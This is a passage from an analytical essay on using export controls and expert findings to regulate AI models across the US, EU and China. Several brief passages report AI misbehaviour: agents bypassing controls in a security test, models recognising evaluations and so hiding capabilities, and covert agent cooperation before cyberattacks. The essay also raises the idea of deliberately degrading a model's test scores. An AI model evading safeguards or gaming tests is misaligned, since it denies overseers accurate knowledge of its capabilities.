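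The House seems to have thought that existing law did not cover remote use. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend BIS's authority to foreigners who use controlled technology remotely. A court could read the bill as a clarification, but its sponsors would have had little need for it if BIS already had the power that Lutnick used.

Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable and has employees in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June. It argued that the directive went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). The Act bars most suits, but courts have not ruled out all claims of that kind. The government lifted the controls a week after Legion sued, which may have left the judge little to decide.

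Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could take a more orderly approach by identifying the technical parameters that concern it and publishing a temporary 0Y521 entry, as it did for the satellite-image software. Every developer would then know whether its model was covered. But BIS would need a measurable description of a dangerous model, and its only published attempt was the 10^26 threshold that it had just abandoned.

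### Could export law stop a training run?

The June directive applied only to transactions with a foreign element. Two models still went offline because Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones. A developer without foreign users or staff might not have had to take its models offline.

Suppose a laboratory in Texas trains a very capable model on chips it already owns. All its staff are American citizens, the weights stay in the building, and no one outside has access. Even if BIS listed the model, the weights and the training code, the laboratory would not need a licence. Nothing leaves the country, so there is no export. No foreign person receives technology or source code, so there is no deemed export. There is no in-country transfer either, because under the EAR such a transfer takes place within a foreign country.

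BIS also regulates some of what Americans do, apart from what they ship. A US person, meaning a citizen, permanent resident or American company, generally needs a licence to support work on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or missiles in the situations the EAR describe, and to support military intelligence in certain countries. In May 2025 BIS warned that these rules could apply to Americans who help train AI models for companies headquartered in China or other embargoed countries, if they know the model is for such a use. The Texas laboratory, however, is training a general-purpose model for itself, and the chance that someone might misuse it almost certainly does not count as support for a weapons programme.

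Changing one fact at a time shows where the law begins to apply.

If the laboratory hires an engineer from India who is in Texas on a work visa, giving her the weights could be a deemed export to India. BIS could require a licence by adding the weights to its control list or by sending the laboratory a letter. But the laboratory could carry on without her or keep her away from the controlled material. Excluding foreign staff would harm a large developer, because many leading researchers are foreign, and Rozenshtein notes that it might also remove the people best able to fix the security problem. Even so, the licence requirement would slow the training run, not prohibit it.

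If the laboratory copies the weights to a data centre in Norway, it exports them, even if it owns the data centre and only Americans work there. Since BIS rescinded entry 4E091, no published entry has required a licence for weights as such. To require one, the government would need to publish a new entry, send another letter or have evidence of a forbidden use.

If the laboratory checks every customer's passport in advance and sells access only to American citizens in the United States, a directive like the one of 12 June would not restrict those sales.

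If the laboratory published the weights online, people in any country could download them. The EAR do not cover most software that anyone can download freely. An order barring the laboratory from publishing the weights would also be open to challenge under the rulings that treat code as speech.

Chip controls have a similar gap. If a cloud provider in Virginia buys chips in the United States and rents them to a Chinese company, no chip leaves the country. As worded, the November 2026 rule does not seem to cover that rental. BIS would have to rely on its rules for US persons and show that the provider knew about a weapons or intelligence use.

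The government does have leverage over domestic work. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's voluntary process. By then Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on future releases, which no export rule could have required. A developer that earns much of its money abroad has good reason to accept such terms, but a laboratory that sells nothing, or works only for an American agency, has much less to lose. Even with a cooperative company, this leverage comes from the power to restrict who receives a model after it exists.

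### The same tests in the EU

A laboratory in Lyon that trained a model in-house on its own computers would not need an authorisation under the EU's dual-use regulation, because it would not be sending anything out of the EU.

None of the reported additions to the 500 series covers AI models or their weights. The laboratory would need an authorisation to send weights to a server in Singapore only if a national list covered them or the French authority invoked a catch-all control, for example because the buyer was developing biological weapons. A customer in Singapore who only queried the model would receive neither the software nor the weights, so treating the query as an export would be as difficult as it is in the United States.

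Because the EU has no general deemed-export rule, the laboratory could give an Indian employee who lives in Lyon full access to the weights. The nearest EU equivalent is the Article 8 control on technical assistance, which covers services such as advice, training and repair. It applies when a provider in the EU helps someone in a non-EU country or a resident of such a country who is in the EU temporarily. The control could therefore cover help given to a visiting researcher from India, but it does not cover help given to the employee in Lyon.

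Even then, the assistance normally has to relate to an item in Annex I, such as a listed chip, and the provider needs an authorisation only under the conditions that apply to exporters under Article 4's catch-all control. Member states can extend the rule to unlisted items, but it would still cover only help given to someone from outside the EU. A French team that trains a model for itself gives no such help, so the rule would not apply to it.

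| What the developer does | United States | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens train a model on domestic chips and keep it in-house | No licence | No authorisation |
| A foreign employee living locally receives the weights | Licence if BIS lists the weights or sends a letter | No authorisation |
| The company copies the weights to a server abroad | Licence if BIS lists the weights or sends a letter | Authorisation under a national list or a catch-all control |
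| A customer abroad queries the model | Disputed | Probably no authorisation |

### China's draft list

China, a major AI developer outside Wassenaar, is writing its own list. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

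The draft covers companies that deploy a restricted model overseas, but not foreigners who use one through a website, an app or a programming interface, which is the kind of access Lutnick's letter cut off. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through open-source releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for new open-source exports. This suits Chinese developers, many of whom release their weights for anyone to download.

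Until the final list replaces the draft, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk explains in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). Law360's *China Tightens Export Controls On AI, Biotech Technologies* reports 40 additions to the registration list, covering biotechnology and solar power as well as AI. As reported, these controls also apply only when technology goes abroad, so a laboratory in Hangzhou could train a restricted model for use inside China without an export licence.

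## Could an AI finding enter law by the same route?

The United States and China based their AI controls on their own security assessments. A government could also base controls on an AI finding, which is a statement by an international or expert body that an AI system or class of systems has reached a certain capability or level of risk. Such a finding has no treaty force. Wassenaar's lists don't either, but governments have copied them into national rules, and exporters can go to prison for ignoring those rules.

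### Who could issue a finding

Governments commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of its advisory panel, and the report lists China among them but not the United States. The advisers gave only technical feedback, and the writers had full discretion over the text. The report contains no policy recommendations and, according to a disclaimer, doesn't necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. Nominating an adviser therefore doesn't commit a government to the report's conclusions.

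In August 2025 the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity for three years, and no more than two may share a nationality or affiliation. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary report a year and can add shorter thematic briefs. The Assembly limited their work to the non-military domain. A finding about terrorists who misuse a commercial model would probably fall within that limit, but one about a state's weapons programme might not.

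The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, published on 1 July 2026, warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The panel became more specific in September, after AI agents breached safeguards during a security test involving Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. It pointed to weaknesses in network isolation, credential handling, monitoring and training, according to IBTimes UK's *UN-Backed AI Panel Warns Safeguards Are 'Unravelling' After Agents Bypassed Test Controls* (2026).

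Government institutes have their own group, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* explains that the group dropped its old name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in December 2025 as it concentrated on measurement. The network completed its first guidance document in 2026. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the guidance, which advises outside testers on choosing benchmarks (standard tests), making results comparable and getting a model to show its full ability. All of this concerns method, and AISI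 mentions no score at which a model becomes dangerous.

The network resembles an export-control regime more than the two expert bodies do, because governments belong to it. They also pursue their own aims there. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) promises to "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. The institutes depend on access to new models, and a government can interrupt that access. Linford (2026) reports in *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* that Washington had asked American laboratories to withhold new models from the British institute and dropped the request only in October 2026.

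### What the regimes have done about AI

None of the four regimes has published an entry for AI models as such. The Australia Group is the natural place for an entry on AI models and biological weapons, and its members have begun to discuss AI. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) says their June 2026 discussions of AI dealt with the proliferation risks of emerging technologies. *As AI worsens WMD threat, Australia must lead response*, a commentary in the Australian policy site The Strategist, urges the group to prioritize this work.

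The Australia Group has the committees it would need to consider an AI finding. *The Australia Group at 40* (Brockmann 2025) describes a permanent meeting of technical experts on new and evolving technologies, which replaced an ad hoc group. Licensing officials consider proposals in a separate Implementation Meeting, and their decisions on the lists usually need no further approval from the plenary.

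One existing entry comes close to AI. In 2021 the members agreed to control software for certain DNA synthesizers if the software can design and build functional genetic elements from digital sequence data. BIS adopted the control that October as entry 2D352, using section 1758. The entry would cover an AI program designed for a listed machine, but not a chatbot that explains laboratory methods, because the chatbot wasn't designed for a synthesizer.

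Brockmann gives several reasons why a broader entry would take longer. Experts struggle to write parameters for a technology whose technical characteristics are still changing. Governments don't want to lose economic opportunities and may disagree about the risk. Many therefore prefer to warn companies and laboratories, and to rely on catch-all controls when an export looks suspicious.

### How a finding differs from a list entry

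| | List entry | AI finding |
|---|---|---|
| Who agrees it | Governments, by consensus | Experts, or institutes that test models |
| What it describes | A class of items with stated properties | A judgement about what a system can do or how risky it is |
| How an exporter checks it | By measuring the product or reading its specification | By repeating a test, if the questions and settings are available |
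| How long it stays accurate | Often years | Sometimes months |

When governments agree on a control-list entry for reaction vessels, each promises the others that it will control those vessels. A scientific finding does not commit any government to anything, even if forty scientists agree on it unanimously.

The biology findings show how large the gap can be between measuring what a model can do and judging the risk it poses. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That result doesn't establish whether a novice with o3 could make a weapon, because the novice would still have to obtain equipment and regulated materials and carry out complex procedures.

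Researchers can get closer to an answer with an uplift study, which compares people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Earlier uplift studies found little or no effect, but a more recent one found that models without safeguards gave substantial help. Even in these studies, researchers often substitute a similar but harmless task, such as growing low-risk bacteria, because studying the real one could break the law or spread dangerous information.

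An exporter may also be unable to repeat the test, because its details may not be published as a regime's lists are. According to AISI, Canada's institute recommends that testers disclose as much as possible but withhold sensitive details of tests on biological and other weapons. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House has kept an entire framework for evaluating advanced AI from the public.

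AI findings go out of date much faster than Wassenaar's parameters, some of which lasted 25 years before members deleted them. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that AI agents could reliably finish some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. They also noted that the earlier uplift studies quickly became outdated as models improved.

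### One finding, five legal powers

Suppose the next International AI Safety Report says that general-purpose AI models scoring above 80% on the Pathogen Protocol Test (an invented test) give a novice serious help with biological weapons. Publication alone would not create a new licence requirement for any exporter in the United States or the EU. How officials could act on the finding depends on which legal power they use.

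| Power | Role of the finding | Words that decide |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US list rule | Informs | The Secretary "shall establish and maintain" the list |
| Section 1758 | Informs | The process must "be informed by multiple sources" |
| Notice to one company | Informs | "Unacceptable risk" |
| Article 17(1) | Does not count | Commitments that states "have accepted as members of" the regimes |
| EU national list | Informs | "Public security" |

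BIS could list the models the next day, with or without the finding. Preventing the spread of weapons of mass destruction is a stated purpose of the Export Control Reform Act, so BIS could cite the finding in the preamble to its rule, but it could also ignore the finding. Even the US government's own technology lists have no automatic effect on exporters. The *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, updates an official list of critical and emerging technologies, which agencies use to decide where to focus their research. An exporter needs a licence for one of these technologies only if the EAR separately require it. If BIS did act on the finding and the experts turned out to be wrong, the Act's bar on most lawsuits would make the rule hard to overturn.

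Section 1758 gives outside evidence a clearer place. The U.S. Code's *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies* requires the interagency process to "be informed by multiple sources" of information, including public information. An advisory committee could also bring the finding to officials' attention. It must meet at least every 120 days and look five or ten years ahead, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §4817*. But officials would still have to decide that the technology was "essential to the national security of the United States", and a model can be dangerous without being essential. They would also have to consider the technology's development abroad, and an American control might achieve little if Chinese developers already offered models that scored above 80%. If officials still imposed a control, the State Department would have to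 propose it to a regime, probably the Australia Group. The finding could then lead to an agreed list entry of the usual kind.

A notice to one company is the fastest option. The EAR's rule on chemical and biological weapons lets BIS require a licence when it sees an "unacceptable risk" that an item will be used for such weapons. The finding would be useful evidence of that risk, and this rule would fit better than the one on military intelligence that Commerce cited against Anthropic. But the rule refers to specific exports, or to specified items going to a certain end user, so a letter covering every foreign customer would again be open to challenge.

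Few companies would want to test the point. Commerce threatened Anthropic with criminal charges in June, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Officials can also ask a company to limit a release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI at first limited its GPT-5.6 model to "trusted partners" at the government's request, to allow time to assess its capabilities. The government did not wait for an international body in either case.

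The finding could also matter under the American catch-all rules, which apply without a letter when an exporter knows of a weapons use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness that such a use is highly probable. A general warning about a model gives the exporter no information about a particular customer's plans. But if a customer had already behaved suspiciously, a published finding would make it harder for the exporter to argue that it saw no danger.

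The finding does not qualify under Article 17(1), because the Commission can copy only regime commitments and treaty obligations, and scientists who serve in a personal capacity do not accept commitments or obligations on behalf of their governments. The network of institutes looks more promising, since France and the EU belong to it and the regulation does not define "export control arrangements", but its members have agreed on how to test models, not to control exports.

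Governments could make the missing commitment, as they did for the 500 series. Their legal basis would be stronger in the Australia Group than in Wassenaar because all EU member states participate in the Australia Group, so nobody could object that Cyprus was not a member. The finding might persuade governments to make the commitment, but only the commitment would give the Commission its power.

A single EU government could impose its own control sooner under Article 9, as several already have for other technologies. The finding would help the government justify the control on public security grounds.

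A legislature could also pass a law that automatically covered any model the experts named. Objections to automatic incorporation would be stronger than they are for a Wassenaar list, because a government can at least vote at Wassenaar.

### Drafting the control

To act on the finding, a government would have to turn it into text that an exporter could apply. In the style of the existing lists, an entry might read:

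> Weights of general-purpose AI models that score above 80% on the Pathogen Protocol Test, version 1.0, when tested without safeguards and with access to a web browser and standard biological software.
>
> Note: This entry does not control weights that the developer has published for anyone to download.

The main weakness is that a model's score, unlike the volume of a 2,000-litre tank, depends partly on who measures it. More computing time per question, better instructions or extra tools can raise the score. Bengio and colleagues mention reports that outside testers got better hacking performance from some models than pre-release tests had shown. Models have also become better at recognising tests, so a tester may miss a dangerous capability. A company that wants to export has a reason to prefer a set-up that produces a score of 79%. The drafters could specify every test setting, with help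 from the network's guidance, but the entry would then ignore what users could do with the same model and newer tools.

The drafters would also have to decide whether to publish the questions. If they did, developers could train models on them and weapons makers could read them. If they kept the questions secret, exporters could not classify their own products, and a government laboratory would have to do it for them. That might work for a few large developers, but it would be impractical for the many companies that adapt existing models, because each adaptation could change the score.

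A developer could also train its model to perform badly on virology. The weights would then fall outside the entry, but a buyer might restore the missing skill with further training. The Australia Group closed a similar loophole for reaction vessels by disregarding interchangeable gaskets and seals. An equivalent rule would control any model that a user could readily modify to score above 80%, but the exporter would have to guess what other people could do with it.

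The note on published weights leaves a large gap, but without it the entry would cover software that the EAR mostly do not control and that courts have treated as speech. Many specialised biological tools are already public. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which 23% of the highest-performing tools had high misuse potential, and 61.5% of those were fully open source.

Even for unpublished models, the entry would not affect most foreign customers, because they never receive the weights. Adding remote access to the entry would reopen the dispute over whether using Fable was an export.

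Drafters could instead use a proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. The American threshold of 10^26 operations was easy to apply, but it would probably miss specialised biological models, which need far less computation. A control on models trained with data about dangerous viruses might target the risk more closely. But it would also affect vaccine researchers, who need the same data, and officials would have to rely on the developer's own account of which data it had used.

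### The AI Act's expert alerts

The EU's AI Act of 2024 already gives expert warnings about AI a formal role, but its export rules do not. Under Article 90 of the Act, a scientific panel of independent experts can send a "qualified alert" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The panel can do this if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. It must set out the facts and its reasons.

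The Commission may then demand documents from the model's provider and evaluate the model, itself or through outside experts. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, it can ask the provider to reduce that risk. It can also ask the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had these enforcement powers since 2 August 2026.

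The Act names the experts who can send an alert and sets out what may follow, though an alert does not oblige the Commission to act against a model. The hypothetical finding could therefore be more useful under the Act than under export law. In an alert, the EU's experts could rely on the work of the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, although neither has formal status under the Act.

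The test score could also matter under the Act, which imposes extra duties on providers of models with "high-impact capabilities". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has these capabilities. Evaluators can also use benchmarks to identify such models, and the Commission can supplement those benchmarks by delegated act. In a control list, an unreliable score would help define a crime. It does less harm under the Act, because the Commission can examine a particular model before deciding what to do.

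The Act's scope is almost the opposite of an export control's. It covers models that providers place on the EU market, wherever they were developed, and generally does not apply to research and development before that. The Commission could have a model withdrawn from sale in the EU while its French developer continued to sell it in Singapore.

### American proposals to block training

The United States has no equivalent procedure, and its export rules would not stop a Texas laboratory from training a model for its own use, though some recent proposals would. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for leading developers that would require risk assessments and outside testing and let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build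 the next one. David Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had gone further in September with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to the magazine Reason, the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it, and Amodei's plan is only an outline.

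Under Amodei's plan, outside testers could provide the evidence an official needs to block a training run. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a finding could help show that a system had one of the traits Congress had listed. Both proposals would apply to purely domestic work.

But the hypothetical finding would be hard to use before training begins, because there would be no model to test yet. An official deciding whether to block a run would have to rely on the planned amount of computation, on forecasts or on tests of an earlier model. The official could act on tests of the new model only by stopping the run partway through, when the developer might already have a dangerous model.

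### Should AI have its own supplier group?

The main argument for an AI supplier group is that governments already have licensing offices, penalties and years of practice in copying shared lists into law. Countries outside a group may also find it worthwhile to follow its lists. Brockmann points to a growing body of research suggesting that states with comprehensive controls become more trusted partners in advanced technology.

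One objection is that export-control lists work best for things a customs officer can inspect, while model weights can be emailed across a border. Brockmann thinks even the Australia Group should explain the limits of list-based controls and make more use of other controls when technology is transferred electronically.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposes a different way to use trade. A new international organisation would certify countries according to how well they oversee AI. Governments could then ban exports of specialised chips and other AI inputs to uncertified countries, and ban imports of goods made with the help of AI developed there. This would avoid the need to define a dangerous model in a control list, but governments would have to accept an outside judgement of their own regulators, which none of the four regimes requires of its members.

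China is outside Wassenaar and the Australia Group, which is a serious problem for any supplier group. If Western governments restricted their own models, foreign buyers could switch to Chinese ones, many of which anyone can download. The group might still be effective where its members control a scarce input, such as advanced chip-making equipment, but that supports controlling the equipment rather than the models.

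China could also apply matching controls without joining, as it has agreed to do with the missile regime's guidelines. The US and Chinese governments began a dialogue on AI in September, when Xi Jinping visited the White House (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI*, 2026). Unofficial talks on biology had already produced the *Joint Statement on Shared Priorities for Strengthened Biosecurity and Responsible AI-Biotechnology Innovation* (2026), in which the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association call for cooperation to stop non-state actors from misusing modern biology. Neither organisation can commit its government to an export control, but preventing terrorism may be the easiest shared interest for the two countries to find.

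Critics also doubt that a supplier group could keep up with AI. The Australia Group meets at most twice a year, and some analysts expected it to produce results more often because its members are like-minded. Brockmann answers that outside observers and governments may disagree about when a control is appropriate, and that members must consult carefully to reach consensus. The intrusion-software entry supports him, since companies found serious faults in a text that 41 governments had accepted. But an AI test could easily stop being useful before such a careful process ends. The UN panel could publish a thematic brief much sooner, though governments would still have to draft a control and agree on it.

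The last dispute is over who has the right to make the rules. China has sponsored three UN General Assembly resolutions on the peaceful use of technology, and Brockmann treats them as part of developing states' renewed criticism of the regimes. The Australia Group chooses its own members and deliberates in secret, yet its lists affect trade with non-members. Brockmann recommends that it explain itself better, publish more guidance and encourage more countries to join or adhere.

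The UN panel has a broader base, with members from all five UN regions. Governments could ask it to make the findings and let a supplier group write the controls. This would give countries outside the group some say in the evidence, but it could damage the panel, whose members can write freely partly because their conclusions have no automatic consequences. If one sentence about a test score could close an export market, governments and companies would have a much stronger reason to fight over the panel's membership and the wording of its reports. Governments could raise these disputes in the General Assembly session that begins in September 2027, when the Assembly can reconsider the panel's terms of reference.
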